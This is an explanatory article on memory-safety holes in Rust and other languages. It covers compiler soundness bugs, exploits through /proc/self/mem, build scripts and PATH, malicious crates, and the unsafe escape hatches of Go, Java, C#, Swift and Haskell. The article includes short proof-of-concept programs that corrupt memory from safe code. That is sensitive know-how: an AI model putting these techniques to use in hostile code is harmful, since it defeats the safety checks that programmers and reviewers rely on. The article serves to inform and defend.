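On 22 August 2026, the new solver became the default for all trait work in nightly builds. In *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, lcnr (2026), one of the compiler's developers, describes it as the largest single change to the compiler since Rust's first release. The solver fixes more than 200 known issues, but it also stops some existing code from compiling. lcnr expects that removing the old solver will make it possible to fix the remaining holes in the type system, but the switch alone doesn't close issue 25860.

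The new solver has not yet replaced the old one in the stable compiler. In September 2026, its developers proposed the switch for Rust 1.101, according to *Monthly updates* (2026) from Hexcat, a company that works on the compiler. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026), published on 12 November, does not list the switch among the main changes. The latest stable version, described in the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.1* (2026) on 27 November, only corrects an error in 1.100.0. Rust normally publishes a new version every six weeks, so 1.101 should appear in late December.

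#### The missing conditions on binders

After the solver, the compiler needs a way to attach conditions to binders. The type of a pointer to `relabel` could then include the condition that `'data` outlives `'out`. The compiler would check this condition and reject a program that chose `'static` for `'out` and a short lifetime for `'data`.

The Rust Project expects this to fix most of the holes that involve implied bounds. But the compiler must first be able to reason about lifetimes that nobody has chosen yet, which requires a new internal representation of lifetime conditions. In September 2026, Hexcat's developers were still working out how to combine this representation with the existing one. The roadmap lists the final check under "Future", with no date.

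### What Sim and colleagues found in 30 reports

Issue 25860 is one of many soundness bugs in the Rust compiler. Sim and colleagues searched for soundness bugs reported between January 2022 and September 2025. They started with 969 reports about the type system and filtered them by label, which left 320. After reading these and removing duplicates, they had 23, to which they added seven from the earlier survey of `rustc` bugs.

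| Consequence | Reports | Fixed by Rust 1.93.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | 11 | 7 |
| Similar programs treated differently | 17 | 10 |
| A harmless library update could break other crates | 1 | 1 |
| Misleading behaviour | 1 | 0 |

Many of the bugs can't compromise memory safety. In one case, the compiler lets a function return an array of `'static` references made from a short-lived reference, but only if the array has length zero. This is inconsistent, but an empty array contains no reference that could dangle.

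Seven of the 11 bugs that can cause memory errors involve implied bounds, and they include every implied-bounds bug in the collection. The compiler dropped such bounds for closures (functions that can use variables from the surrounding code) and in several situations that involve traits, as well as for function pointers. Six of the 11 involve trait objects, including three that also involve implied bounds, and only one involves neither.

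A trait object can turn a short lifetime into `'static` without any implied bound, as this program adapted from Sim and colleagues shows:

```rust
trait Holder { type Item; }
impl<T: ?Sized> Holder for T { type Item = &'static i32; }

fn inner<T: ?Sized>(v: <T as Holder>::Item) -> &'static i32 { v }

fn extend<'a>(v: &'a i32) -> &'static i32 {
    inner::<dyn Holder<Item = &'a i32>>(v)
}
```

The second line implements the trait `Holder` for every type and sets the associated type `Item` to `&'static i32`. (`?Sized` includes types whose size isn't known at compile time, such as trait objects.) The function `inner` can therefore return any `Item` as a `'static` reference.

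But Rust also gives every trait object a built-in implementation of its own trait. For the trait object in the last function, this implementation sets `Item` to `&'a i32`. The type then has two conflicting implementations, which Rust is supposed to forbid. The compiler uses `&'a i32` to check the call and `&'static i32` to check the body of `inner`, so the short-lived reference comes back as `'static`. Rust's developers have known about this hole since 2019, and the roadmap also lists its fix under "Future".

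#### How long the bugs last

On average, a bug was first reported 1,291 days, or about three and a half years, after the first stable release that contained it. The longest gap was 3,552 days. Seven of the bugs appeared in the same release as the language features needed to trigger them, so more testing before release might have caught them.

Sim and colleagues started with reports from 2022, so they left out bugs from Rust's early years that somebody found quickly, which makes the average longer. They also couldn't include bugs that nobody has found yet, which makes it shorter.

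The 18 fixed bugs took an average of 324 days from report to repair. This average understates repair time because it excludes the 12 bugs that were still open. One of them, the soundness hole that cve-rs exploits, was by then more than ten years old.

Part of the difficulty is that Rust has no complete description of what the compiler should accept. Implied bounds depend on which types are "well-formed", but the official reference manual does not define that term. An older design document defines it but omits some of today's types. Neither the manual nor Rust's other specification makes clear which bounds the compiler should check when it converts a function with lifetime parameters to a function pointer, the step that fails in issue 25860.

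### Two holes reported in 2026

#### Destroying an array while indexing it

On 4 August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported issue 160525. The company's AI model Claude had found it during the work behind *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Anthropic's comparison of four bug-finding methods. The researchers had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code cannot confuse types or misuse memory, and it found counterexamples.

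The program in the report is five lines long. In an expression such as `&mut grid[0][j]`, the second index `j` can be a whole block of code that runs before the program has the final reference. As Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes it, the program does the following:

1. It creates an array that contains another array, which in turn contains a `Box` with an integer on the heap.
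2. It starts to take a mutable reference to an element of the inner array.
3. To calculate the second index, it runs a block that moves the inner array out of the outer one and drops it. This frees the integer.
4. It completes the reference, which now leads to freed memory.

The borrow checker should detect that the program destroys the array in the middle of borrowing from it, but it checks the move and the borrow separately. Unlike `extend`, the program needs no traits, function pointers or named lifetimes. Miri reports a use-after-free when it runs the program.

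Other users traced the bug to the nightly build of 23 April 2019. That build enabled non-lexical lifetimes, a more precise analysis that lets a borrow end at its last use instead of at the end of a block. The bug had therefore existed for more than seven years. On 3 December 2026 the issue was still open, and a contributor was working on a fix.

Claude found several dozen problems with Rust's type safety. Some now have fixes, and others still need checking. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and asked experienced Rust developers to confirm this example before he filed it.

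#### Assigning to a field

Issue 164250, reported on 13 October 2026 by jsnell, in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*, concerns types that restrict what they may contain. The smallest version came from another contributor, theemathas. With different names, it looks like this:

```rust
struct Keeper<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Keeper<T> {
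    fn drop(&mut self) {}
}

fn main() {
    let text = String::from("secret");
    let mut k = Keeper(None);
    k.0 = Some(&text);
}
```

The bound `T: 'static` means that a `Keeper` may not contain short-lived references. The program creates an empty `Keeper`, which is allowed. It then stores a reference to the local variable `text` in the field `k.0`. The compiler should reject this line but accepts it.

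Variance is again part of the problem, because it lets the compiler treat the empty `Keeper` as one for `'static` references when the program creates it and as one for shorter-lived references when the program fills it. This is harmless for most types, but here it breaks the bound, and the compiler doesn't check the bound again after the change.

The program above does no damage because its `drop` method is empty. But a `drop` method may rely on the bound and treat the reference as valid forever. In jsnell's original program, `drop` saves the reference in a global list. Rust calls `drop` when `k` goes out of scope, then frees `text`. When the program later reads the list, it prints a different string, which probably reused the freed memory. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in running programs, stops the program with an error.

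Owen (2026) reports in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that variants of the program work on versions as old as Rust 1.4, from 2015. A contributor called maxdexh wrote a variant that puts two values in an array without assigning to any field. In maxdexh's view, the compiler generally fails to check such bounds when it infers that two types must match. If so, fixing only field assignments would leave part of the hole open.

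The Rust Project gave the issue high priority, which is below its top level, "critical". As of 14 October, it had not announced a date for a fix. It pointed to the new trait solver, the new representation of lifetime conditions and Project Zero as longer-term work on this kind of bug.

Around 178 soundness issues were open in early December 2026, according to Faisal. Not all of them affect users of stable Rust. Sim and colleagues excluded ten reports labeled "unsound" because they concerned experimental features, and the total probably includes similar reports.

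### How much these bugs matter

Many Rust programmers think compiler soundness bugs matter little because nobody runs into them by accident. To trigger issue 25860, a programmer has to write a function with an unused nested reference, convert the function to a pointer and call it with a special global value. Programmers have no reason to do this in ordinary code. In its note on issue 164250, the Rust Project says that an exploit needs a deliberately malicious `drop` method and that a bug which stayed hidden for 11 years "cannot actually be that easy to hit".

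In the forum discussion *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)?!*, one user argues that Rust's guarantee is meant to protect programmers from their own mistakes, such as a subtle error in code they wrote six months earlier, and was never meant to make untrusted code safe to run. By that standard, a hole that takes deliberate effort to trigger hardly weakens the guarantee.

Another user in the discussion would like to be able to treat a stranger's source code as harmless if the compiler accepts it with `unsafe` disabled. Owen likewise considers issue 164250 a real gap for systems that compile and run code from people they don't trust, or that take the absence of `unsafe` as proof of memory safety. A hostile author can deliberately write a strange combination of features to trigger a bug.

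When a hole goes unreported for years, the delay is good evidence that programmers rarely hit it by accident. Sim and colleagues point out that an affected program compiles silently and may show no immediate problem, so some accidents could have gone unnoticed. If accidents were common, though, programmers would probably have traced at least some of the resulting crashes to the compiler. The delay is weak evidence of how hard a hole is to find on purpose. Issue 160525 went unreported for seven years, until researchers used an AI model to look for such bugs.

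Some of the holes require only simple code. In *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет*, a post on a Russian Linux forum, shdown (2026) considers issue 164250 remarkable because the code is so simple, whereas earlier holes required convoluted code to get past the compiler. The post's example produces a use-after-free in about 20 lines, without a global list or an explicit `'static` bound on the type.

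The Rust Project acknowledges that these bugs have rarely, if ever, affected systems in real use, but it expects one of them to become the basis of an attack if they remain open. It gives this as a reason for Project Zero. For most programs today, mistakes in unsafe code are a much larger risk. The compiler bugs matter more to anyone who relies on the compiler to contain code from an untrusted author, because ways around its checks are publicly documented.

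## Breaking memory safety through files, processes and the build

On Linux, a Rust program with no unsafe code of its own can corrupt its own memory by writing to a file, even if the compiler has no bugs and every library the program uses is sound. The operating system and the build tools provide several such ways to break memory safety, and Rust's setting for banning unsafe code doesn't prevent them.

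### What `forbid(unsafe_code)` rejects

A programmer can ban unsafe code from a crate by writing `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of its main source file. `unsafe_code` is a lint, an optional check that the compiler runs on source code. `forbid` turns every violation into an error and, unlike `deny`, doesn't let individual modules permit unsafe code again.

According to Rust's compiler manual, the `unsafe_code` lint rejects unsafe blocks and attributes such as `no_mangle`. Debian's *lint-unsafe-code.rs*, a compiler test, shows that it also rejects unsafe functions, unsafe traits and their implementations. Until recently the lint missed `naked`, an attribute for functions written entirely in assembly language, so a crate could contain hand-written machine instructions despite the ban. *Move logic for emitting UNSAFE_CODE for unsafe attributes to attr parsing* (JonathanBrouwer, 2026) extended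 the lint to all unsafe attributes, and the change was due to ship in Rust 1.98 in August 2026.

The ban, `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, covers only the crate that declares it, so that crate's dependencies may still contain unsafe code. Rust's *Lint Levels* explains that Cargo turns lints off when it compiles dependencies, to hide their warnings from the user, and that this overrides any `forbid` in their source. A reply to behnam (2018) on Cargo's issue tracker adds that Cargo leaves lints on for dependencies in a local folder. A downloaded crate can therefore declare the ban, contain an unsafe block and still compile for everyone who uses it. Its author would see the error when compiling the crate locally but could ignore it.

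Procedural macros, which are functions that the compiler runs to generate source code, can also insert unsafe code into crates that deny it. Most lints ignore code generated by another crate's macro, because the user can't correct it. In *#[deny] in expansion of proc macro is ignored* (2018), the developer japaric welcomed the fact that macros no longer needed special annotations to insert unsafe code into these crates. However, the blog post *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word* describes macro-generated code that did trigger a lint error.

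A build script, usually called `build.rs`, is a separate program that Cargo compiles and runs before compiling the crate, for example to find a C library. A ban on unsafe code in the crate's main file doesn't apply to the build script. The Rust Project's goal for sandboxed build scripts compares an unrestricted build script to "an enormous unsafe block" that the community can't realistically review in full.

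A build script can also change the linker's settings, for instance to add compiled C code to the program. The lint checks only Rust source, so it misses this code. If the C code defines its own `malloc`, it can cause the same name clash that makes `no_mangle` unsafe.

### Five ways to reach memory from safe code

*Counterexamples in Safe Rust* (Hassnain and Stanford, 2024) collects programs that break memory safety without the `unsafe` keyword. The programs follow five patterns: file access, running commands, compiler bugs, build-time changes and environment variables. Those that exploit compiler bugs extend a reference's lifetime to `'static`, much as cve-rs does. The other four patterns work even if the compiler is correct.

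#### Memory as a file

Linux presents information about running programs as files. The path `/proc/self/mem` represents the memory of whichever process opens it, and each position in the file corresponds to a memory address. As lcamtuf, in *Weekend trivia*, points out, simply printing the file produces an error, because a program first has to move to a particular position. The following safe code does that:

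```rust
let x: i32 = 1;
let address = &x as *const i32 as u64;
let mut memory = OpenOptions::new().write(true).open("/proc/self/mem")?;
memory.seek(SeekFrom::Start(address))?;
memory.write_all(&2i32.to_ne_bytes())?;
println!("{x}");
```

The second line converts a reference to a number, which safe code may do. The program then opens the file, moves to that address and writes the four bytes of the number 2. The compiler would reject `x = 2`, since `x` isn't mutable, but it treats these lines as an ordinary write to a file. The last line may print 2, or it may print 1 because the optimiser may assume that `x` never changes.

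When a program opens `/proc/pid/mem`, Linux performs the same kind of permission check as when a debugger attaches to a process (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_mem(5)*). A process normally passes this check for its own memory.

A longer example by Hassnain and Stanford bypasses bounds checks. It writes a value past the end of a vector, then overwrites one of the three numbers that describe the vector so that the value's index appears valid. An ordinary `vector[index]` then reads the out-of-bounds value. They call the overwritten number the capacity, but bounds checks use the length, so the program can work only if the length is stored at that position.

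#### Commands, builds and environment variables

A program can also start a debugger and use it to change the program's own memory. In the paper's example, a Rust program launches the debugger GDB, attaches it to the program's own process, and sends it an address and a new value. This requires administrator rights.

In the build-time example, a build script installs a wrapper around Cargo. The wrapper alters a source file before each compilation and restores it afterwards, including its timestamps, so the programmer sees only the original source. An attacker could also install a compiler without a borrow checker, so that ordinary-looking code would compile with use-after-free errors.

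The last pattern uses `PATH`, the environment variable that lists the folders where the system looks for commands. The example puts a folder of malicious programs at the front of the list, then runs `ls`, which normally lists files. The system instead runs the attacker's `ls`, which could try to change the Rust program's memory.

Rust's *Allowed-by-default Lints* now describes `set_var`, the function that changes environment variables, as unsafe, so the example no longer compiles unchanged in the 2024 edition. But according to *Meeting proposal*, a discussion paper on Rust and its environment, Rust's developers intended to make the function unsafe only because of conflicts between threads, not because of the danger shown in the example.

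An attacker who can run any command rarely needs to corrupt memory. In August 2026, attackers published a new version of `arrayref`, a crate with about 245 million downloads (Benamou, 2026, *Compromised Rust crates on crates.io silently execute malware at build time*). The new version depended on `proc-macro1`, an imitation of the common crate `proc-macro2`. Its build script downloaded a malicious program (Goregaokar, 2026, *Supply chain attack on arrayref*). Build scripts also run during `cargo check`, which many code editors start automatically, so opening a project could be enough to run the malware.

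### Testing the tools

Hassnain and Stanford ran five analysis tools on nine examples. The tools were Miri, the static analyser Rudra, and Verus, Prusti and Flux, which try to prove programs correct. The table shows how many tools gave each result.

| Example | Detected | Unclear | Missed | Not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file, one value | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory file, vector | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
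| Debugger | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrapper around Cargo | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Malicious `ls` | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| First lifetime bug | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lifetime bug | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trait upcasting | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Large array initialisation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

No tool clearly detected any of the first five examples, which go through the operating system or the build. Most of the unclear results mean only that a tool stopped at a function it didn't support. All seven detections involved compiler bugs, and three of the detections came from Miri.

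The tool versions date from around early 2024, so some results may have changed. The misses are unsurprising, because these tools analyse a program's behaviour under Rust's rules, where a write to `/proc/self/mem` is the same as a write to any other file. Someone looking for this kind of attack needs a tool that lists a crate's uses of files and commands, such as Cargo Scan.

### Looking for the patterns in real libraries

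Hassnain and Stanford ran Cargo Scan on the 500 most-downloaded crates and 500 random ones, then read the results by hand to find public functions whose arguments could trigger one of the five patterns. Running commands was the most common pattern, with 16 cases in the popular crates and 13 in the random ones. Environment variables accounted for eight cases in the popular crates and three in the random ones, and file access for three and four. They found no cases of the other two patterns.

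These numbers are weak evidence about memory safety, because none of the cases that the paper describes in detail corrupts memory by itself. One case is `from_command` in the crate `autocfg`, which runs a command supplied by its caller to find the compiler's version. This is its intended behavior, and it is dangerous only if a program passes it a command from an untrusted source.

The researchers also examined 435 crates with RustSec notices and found five matches. In one, the crate `grep-cli` ran an external program to unpack compressed files. Windows looks for such programs in the current folder first, so someone who used the crate in an attacker's folder could run the attacker's `gz.exe`. Hassnain and Stanford knew of no real attack that used their exact examples.

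### Whether these are holes in Rust

Rust's documentation excludes `/proc/self/mem` from the safety guarantee, mainly for practical reasons. A Rust user argues in *TWiR quote of the week* that including it would require either stopping debuggers from changing memory or marking every function that affects the outside world as unsafe. A program could change its own memory indirectly, for example by editing a start-up script that later does so or by sending a request to the software that runs its virtual machine.

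*Meeting proposal* questions whether `/proc/self/mem` belongs in the same class as a debugger, since the program changes its own memory without help from another process. It asks whether a function that copies a file to `/proc/self/mem` is sound, and whether a general copying program is sound when its user types in the path. The second case makes the exclusion hard to avoid, because if opening a file were an unsafe operation, the program's author would have to rule out every path and link that might lead to the memory file.

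But Rust's safety guarantees don't exclude everything that involves files. A program can map a file into memory, so that its contents look like ordinary data. A change to the file can then cause undefined behaviour. According to the documentation, any library that offers a safe interface to mapped files is fully responsible for preventing safe code from causing this. Rust's developers have therefore had to decide which cases to exclude.

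The exclusion matters more when the code's author is hostile. Honest programmers are very unlikely to open the memory file and write to a meaningful address by accident, so Rust still protects them from their own mistakes, but a hostile author can do it in a few lines. Hassnain and Stanford want researchers to harden Rust against such authors and to look beyond the distinction between safe and unsafe code.

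In *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)?!*, a user wanted to treat a stranger's safe code as harmless. Someone replied that fixing every compiler bug would not make it so, because creating a file will always be a safe operation in Rust. They suggested capability security, where a function can affect a file or network connection only if its caller has given it a handle to that resource. The `cap_std` library offers file functions of this kind, but to rely on them, a reviewer would have to ban the standard library and every crate that indirectly exposes it.

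The compiler's developers don't promise protection from hostile code either. A participant in *The bypass for sandboxing wasm build.rs* writes that the compiler "is not a security barrier", and that making it one would be pointless unless LLVM had the same aim. Neither side disputes that a program without unsafe code can overwrite its own memory. Rust has never promised that a stranger's code is safe to accept just because it lacks the `unsafe` keyword.

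### What sandboxing adds and costs

Rust's documentation recommends sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach, to people who need to block these routes completely.

WebAssembly, an instruction format first designed for web browsers, is one option. A WebAssembly program can access only its own block of memory, and it can't use files or the network unless the host program provides them. Rust code compiled to WebAssembly can't open `/proc/self/mem` unless the host lets it. A compiler bug or a faulty unsafe block could still corrupt the program's own data, but not the host's, as long as the software that runs the WebAssembly code is correct.

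Another option is to run the code in a separate process, which has its own memory. On Linux this isn't enough, because every process has a memory file that other processes may open if they pass the debugger check. The code also has to run in a sandbox that takes away permissions. Trail of Bits' *build-wrap* does this for build scripts, using existing sandbox programs on Linux and macOS.

Both options add overhead when sandboxed code works with the rest of the program. The two sides can't simply pass each other Rust references, so they usually have to copy data, and the host has to check what comes back. Some build scripts also search the system or run other programs for good reasons. In *Cargo security wishlist*, jsbarretto (2026) proposes confining macros and build scripts to WebAssembly by default and letting users exempt crates they trust, which would give those crates back the access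 they had before.

The Rust Project has accepted build sandboxing in principle. In April 2026, a participant in the forum discussion *Build Security* said the main obstacle was that there was nobody to build it. Others doubted it would help much. One pointed out that a library's code normally runs seconds after the build anyway, when the programmer tests the program. Another feared that an incomplete sandbox would give users a false sense of security, and doubted that libraries could ever be properly isolated from trusted code in the same process.

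An attack from 2025 supports the first objection. Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*, describes two malicious crates, `faster_log` and `async_println`, that searched files for the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets. They acted when a programmer ran or tested a project that used them, not during the build, so a sandbox for build scripts would not have stopped them.

An easier defence is to delay using newly published versions of dependencies. Rust 1.100, released in November 2026, added controls to Cargo for this delay, called a "cooldown", according to Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes*. A delay of a few days would have avoided the `arrayref` attack, because the Rust Project removed the malicious version on the day it received the report. The same delay would have done little against `faster_log`, which had been public for four months before anyone reported it.

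## Escape hatches in Go, Java, C#, Swift and Haskell

Most memory-safe languages have escape hatches, but few mark them as strictly as Rust does with its `unsafe` keyword. Most also rely more on runtime checks than Rust does. Go, Java, C# and Haskell use a garbage collector, which frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. Swift counts the references to each object and frees it when none remain. Safe code in these languages therefore needs no borrow checker to prevent use-after-free errors.

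| Language | How the source shows the hatch | Run-time checks on ordinary code | How safety can fail without the hatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | A file imports the package `unsafe` | Array bounds, null pointers | Data races |
| Java | Only the names of certain classes and methods | Array bounds, null pointers, type conversions | Bugs in the run-time system |
| C# | A keyword for pointers, but no mark on some library calls | Array bounds, null pointers, type conversions | Bugs in the run-time system |
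| Swift | Names such as `UnsafePointer`, plus a keyword in strict mode | Array bounds, integer overflow | Data races, if the program doesn't use the stricter concurrency checks |
| Haskell | Names such as `unsafeCoerce` | Bounds of standard arrays | Type-checker bugs |

### Go

Go's `unsafe` package lets a program convert a pointer to one type into a pointer to any other type. A file that uses it must contain `import "unsafe"`, which is easy to search for. But the import covers the whole file, and Go has no way to mark a function whose callers must meet safety conditions. Go programs can also call C code or include assembly files without this import.

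A data race can corrupt memory even in a program that uses none of these. This one is adapted from *There is no memory safety without thread safety*:

```go
type Source interface{ value() int }

type Number struct{ n int }
type Address struct{ p *int }

func (a *Number) value() int  { return a.n }
func (a *Address) value() int { return *a.p }

var shared Source = &Number{42}

func main() {
    go func() {
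        for { copied := shared; copied.value() }
    }()
    zero := 0
    for {
        shared = &Address{&zero}
        shared = &Number{42}
    }
}
```

`Source` is an interface, Go's counterpart to a trait. `Number`, which contains an integer, and `Address`, which contains a pointer to one, both provide its method `value`. The keyword `go` starts a second thread of execution, which repeatedly copies `shared` and calls `value` while the main function keeps switching `shared` between the two types.

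Go stores an interface value in two machine words. As Cheney (2014), in *Ice cream makers and data races*, explains, one identifies the type and the other points to the data. The processor writes them one after the other, which allows this sequence:

1. `shared` holds a `Number` that contains 42.
2. The main function starts to replace it with an `Address` and has so far changed only the type word.
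3. The second thread copies both words. Its copy has the type `Address` but still points to the `Number`.
4. The second thread calls the `value` method of `Address`, which treats 42 as a memory address and tries to read from it.

The program soon crashes with an error that includes the address `0x2a`, which is 42 in hexadecimal. If the number were a valid address, the program would read whatever was stored there, and a method that wrote through the pointer would corrupt it.

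Slices, Go's resizable views of arrays, have the same weakness because each consists of a pointer, a length and a capacity. If one thread switches a variable between a slice of two elements and a slice of a thousand, another thread may read the short slice's pointer with the long slice's length. Go still checks the bounds, but against the wrong length, so an access to element 500 goes far outside the array. A programmer can cause this deliberately by having the program retry until the mismatch occurs.

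The official document *The Go Memory Model* (2022) allows compilers to split reads and writes of large values into separate words, and acknowledges that data races on those values can cause arbitrary memory corruption. Java also permits data races, but a reference is a single word and each object records its own type, so a thread may see an outdated object but never a mixture of two.

Go's race detector quickly finds the error in Jung's program, but it can only report races in code that a test runs. Double Free Dev's *Go's race detector has a mutex blind spot* describes a race that it misses even when the code runs. Jung knows of only anecdotal evidence that such races have violated memory safety in practice, and thinks attackers may find them less useful than ordinary out-of-bounds errors. Go is therefore much closer to a safe language than to C, but a Go program without `import "unsafe"`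 isn't necessarily memory-safe.

### Java

Java has no keyword for unsafe code. Its best-known hatch is `sun.misc.Unsafe`, a class that Java's developers introduced in 2002 for use inside the Java Development Kit (JDK), the standard package of Java tools and libraries. According to Pressler and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 498*, 79 of its 87 methods access memory. Nothing prevented outsiders from calling them, and many library authors did so for speed. The following code writes to an array without a bounds check:

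```java
int[] a = new int[3];
UNSAFE.putInt(a, Unsafe.ARRAY_INT_BASE_OFFSET + 4L * 100, 7);
```

The second argument is a distance in bytes from the start of the array object. The array has no element 100, so the call overwrites whatever is at that position.

Java now has checked replacements for most of these methods. `VarHandle` gives access to fields and array elements, and `MemorySegment` gives access to memory outside the garbage-collected heap. A memory segment has a known size and lifetime, and Java checks both at every access.

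Java's developers are removing the old methods in stages. JDK 23 made the compiler warn about them, and JDK 24 added a warning when a program calls one. In the next stage, calls will throw an exception unless the user permits them. Oracle (2025) planned this for JDK 26, but OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes* don't include it, and neither does InfoQ's (2026) list of features for JDK 27, due in September 2026. OpenJDK's *java*, the manual for an early version of JDK 28, still describes a warning as the default.

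Java programs can also call C code, either through the older Java Native Interface or through the Foreign Function and Memory API, which includes `MemorySegment`. The newer interface checks most operations but can't check what a C function does, or whether a memory block that C returned is as large as the programmer states. The methods for such operations are called "restricted". Whoever starts the program can permit native access for particular modules with `--enable-native-access`. If a module uses native access without permission, Java currently prints a warning, and a future version will throw an exception.

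*Integrity by Default* (Pressler, Buckley and Reinhold, 2023) argues that only an application's developer should be able to give this permission. The developer may not know that an indirect dependency uses an unsafe interface, so including the library doesn't amount to consent. The paper also notes that a Java program can alter its own compiled files before loading them, and leaves that problem to the operating system, much as Rust does with `/proc/self/mem`.

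#### An unsound type system

Amin and Tate (2016), in *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, proved that Java's type checker accepts a program that can treat a value of any type as any other type. With more descriptive names, it looks like this:

```java
static class Evidence<A, B extends A> {}

static class Target<A> {
    <B extends A> A upcast(Evidence<A, B> e, B b) { return b; }
}

static <T, U> U coerce(T t) {
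    Evidence<U, ? super T> e = null;
    Target<U> target = new Target<U>();
    return target.upcast(e, t);
}
```

The condition `B extends A` means that every `B` is also an `A`, so `upcast` may return a `B` as an `A`. The function `coerce` should not compile, because nothing guarantees that every `T` is a `U`. The compiler accepts it for the following reasons:

1. In the type `Evidence<U, ? super T>`, the question mark stands for an unknown type, which can be called `Z`. The words `super T` mean that every `T` is a `Z`.
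2. The declaration of `Evidence` requires its second type to extend its first. The compiler therefore also assumes that every `Z` is a `U`.
3. From these two conditions, it concludes that `upcast` can return a `T` as a `U`.

If `T` is `Integer` and `U` is `String`, no suitable `Z` exists, so a program can't create an `Evidence` object of this type. But Java allows `null` for every class type, and `upcast` never uses its first argument.

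This closely resembles Rust issue 25860, where the compiler also derives a false condition from the type of an argument that a function ignores. The Rust program can read freed memory, whereas the Java program stops with a `ClassCastException`. The Java compiler discards the type parameters after checking them and inserts a cast to `String` where the caller stores the result of `coerce`. When the cast runs, the Java virtual machine checks the object's actual class, which is `Integer`, and throws the exception.

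The flaw dated from 2004, and researchers had since published several proofs that parts of Java were sound. None covered the full combination of features, and those that included the question-mark types left out `null`. Amin and Tate think the flaw might still cause serious problems indirectly, but the run-time check stops it from corrupting memory directly.

#### Just-in-time compilers

A run-time check helps only if it remains in the code the processor executes. The Java virtual machine normally starts by interpreting a program, then uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler to translate the most-used methods into machine code while the program runs. C# and JavaScript systems also use JIT compilers.

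To save time, a JIT compiler removes checks that its analysis marks as unnecessary. For example, if a loop counts from 0 to the last index of an array, the compiled code doesn't need to check each access. In a more complicated loop, the analysis might not account for an addition that overflows and makes the index negative. If the compiler then removes the bounds check, an ordinary array access can read or write outside the array, and no later check will stop it.

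JIT bugs can therefore break memory safety in these languages, much as type-checker bugs can in Rust. If Java's type checker wrongly accepts a program, the virtual machine can still detect a wrong type at run time. Rust doesn't check lifetimes at run time, so a borrow-checker bug can lead directly to a use-after-free. Rust is also exposed to miscompilations.

JIT bugs are especially dangerous in web browsers, which run untrusted JavaScript, and attackers have often exploited these bugs. Apple's Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of attack, disables JIT compilation of JavaScript for this reason. Java's `-Xint` option also turns off the JIT compiler, but programs then run much more slowly.

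### C#

C# has had an `unsafe` keyword since its first version. The keyword allows pointers within a type, method or block, and the compiler rejects it unless the project enables `AllowUnsafeBlocks`. Microsoft's *Improving C# Memory Safety* (2026) explains that callers of an `unsafe` method need the keyword only if a pointer type appears in the method's signature.

The library method `Marshal.ReadByte` avoids this rule because it takes an address as an `IntPtr`, which C# treats as a number. The following line therefore compiles even in a project that bans unsafe code:

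```csharp
byte b = Marshal.ReadByte((IntPtr)address, 0);
```

If the address points into another object, the method returns a byte of that object without an error. If the program can't access the memory at that address, it usually crashes. The `Marshal` and `Unsafe` classes contain many such methods, and programmers have had to rely on convention to know that these methods are dangerous.

Microsoft plans to close this gap in C# 16 with rules that closely resemble Rust's. An `unsafe` method will have a safety contract, and each call to it will have to be inside an `unsafe` block. Microsoft will mark the dangerous methods of `Marshal` and `Unsafe` as `unsafe`. Programmers will have to declare each foreign function either `safe` or `unsafe`.

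Microsoft included parts of the new model in the seventh preview of .NET 11, the platform for C# programs. Microsoft says it released the final version of .NET 11 with C# 15 on 10 November 2026, and it expects to complete the new model in .NET 12. Projects will have to opt in at first, and those that keep the old rules will still be able to call newly marked methods such as `ReadByte` without an `unsafe` block.

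One reason Microsoft gives for the change is that AI-written code is growing faster than people can review it. Under the new rules, the compiler will reject unsafe code unless the project allows it, so Microsoft expects an audit to require only "checking one project property". That check covers the project's own code but not the packages it uses.

### Swift

The Swift Language Steering Group, in *Optional Strict Memory Safety for Swift*, describes Swift as safe by default, with certain "unsafe" constructs for programmers who need to opt out. Most of these have the word in their names, such as `UnsafePointer`, but ordinary Swift code can use them without a special block:

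```swift
let numbers = [1, 2, 3]
let p = numbers.withUnsafeBufferPointer { $0 }
print(p[0])
```

The method `withUnsafeBufferPointer` passes the code in braces a pointer to the array's elements. The pointer is valid only while that code runs, but here the code returns it. Swift may free the array after the second line, which is the last to use `numbers`, so the third line may read freed memory.

Swift's opt-in strict mode, `-strict-memory-safety`, warns about uses of unsafe constructs. The proposal *Opt-in Strict Memory Safety Checking* describes how the standard library marks its unsafe types with `@unsafe`, which makes any declaration that mentions one of them unsafe too. Programmers can acknowledge a use by writing `unsafe` before the expression. A library author can mark a function `@safe` if it handles a pointer internally without exposing callers to the danger.

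Strict mode doesn't replace the separate checks for data races. Jung writes that Swift used to have much the same problem with races as Go, until it added "strict concurrency", which makes the compiler reject most code that could cause races. Older code that doesn't use these checks can still have the problem.

### Haskell

Haskell separates pure functions, which only calculate a result, from actions of type `IO`, which can change data or use files. The function `unsafePerformIO` runs an action inside pure code, and `unsafeCoerce` gives a value any type the programmer chooses. The first can also be used to mix up types:

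```haskell
{-# NOINLINE ref #-}
ref :: IORef [a]
ref = unsafePerformIO (newIORef [])

main = do
  writeIORef ref [42 :: Int]
  pairs <- readIORef ref
  putStrLn (fst (head pairs))
```

An `IORef` is a cell whose contents can change, and the first line ensures that the program creates only one. Because the cell has type `IORef [a]`, each use of it can have a different list type. The program stores a list of integers, then reads it as a list of pairs whose first element is text. It therefore treats 42 as the address of some text and typically crashes. Without `unsafePerformIO`, the program would have to create the cell in an `IO` action, which would fix its contents to one type.

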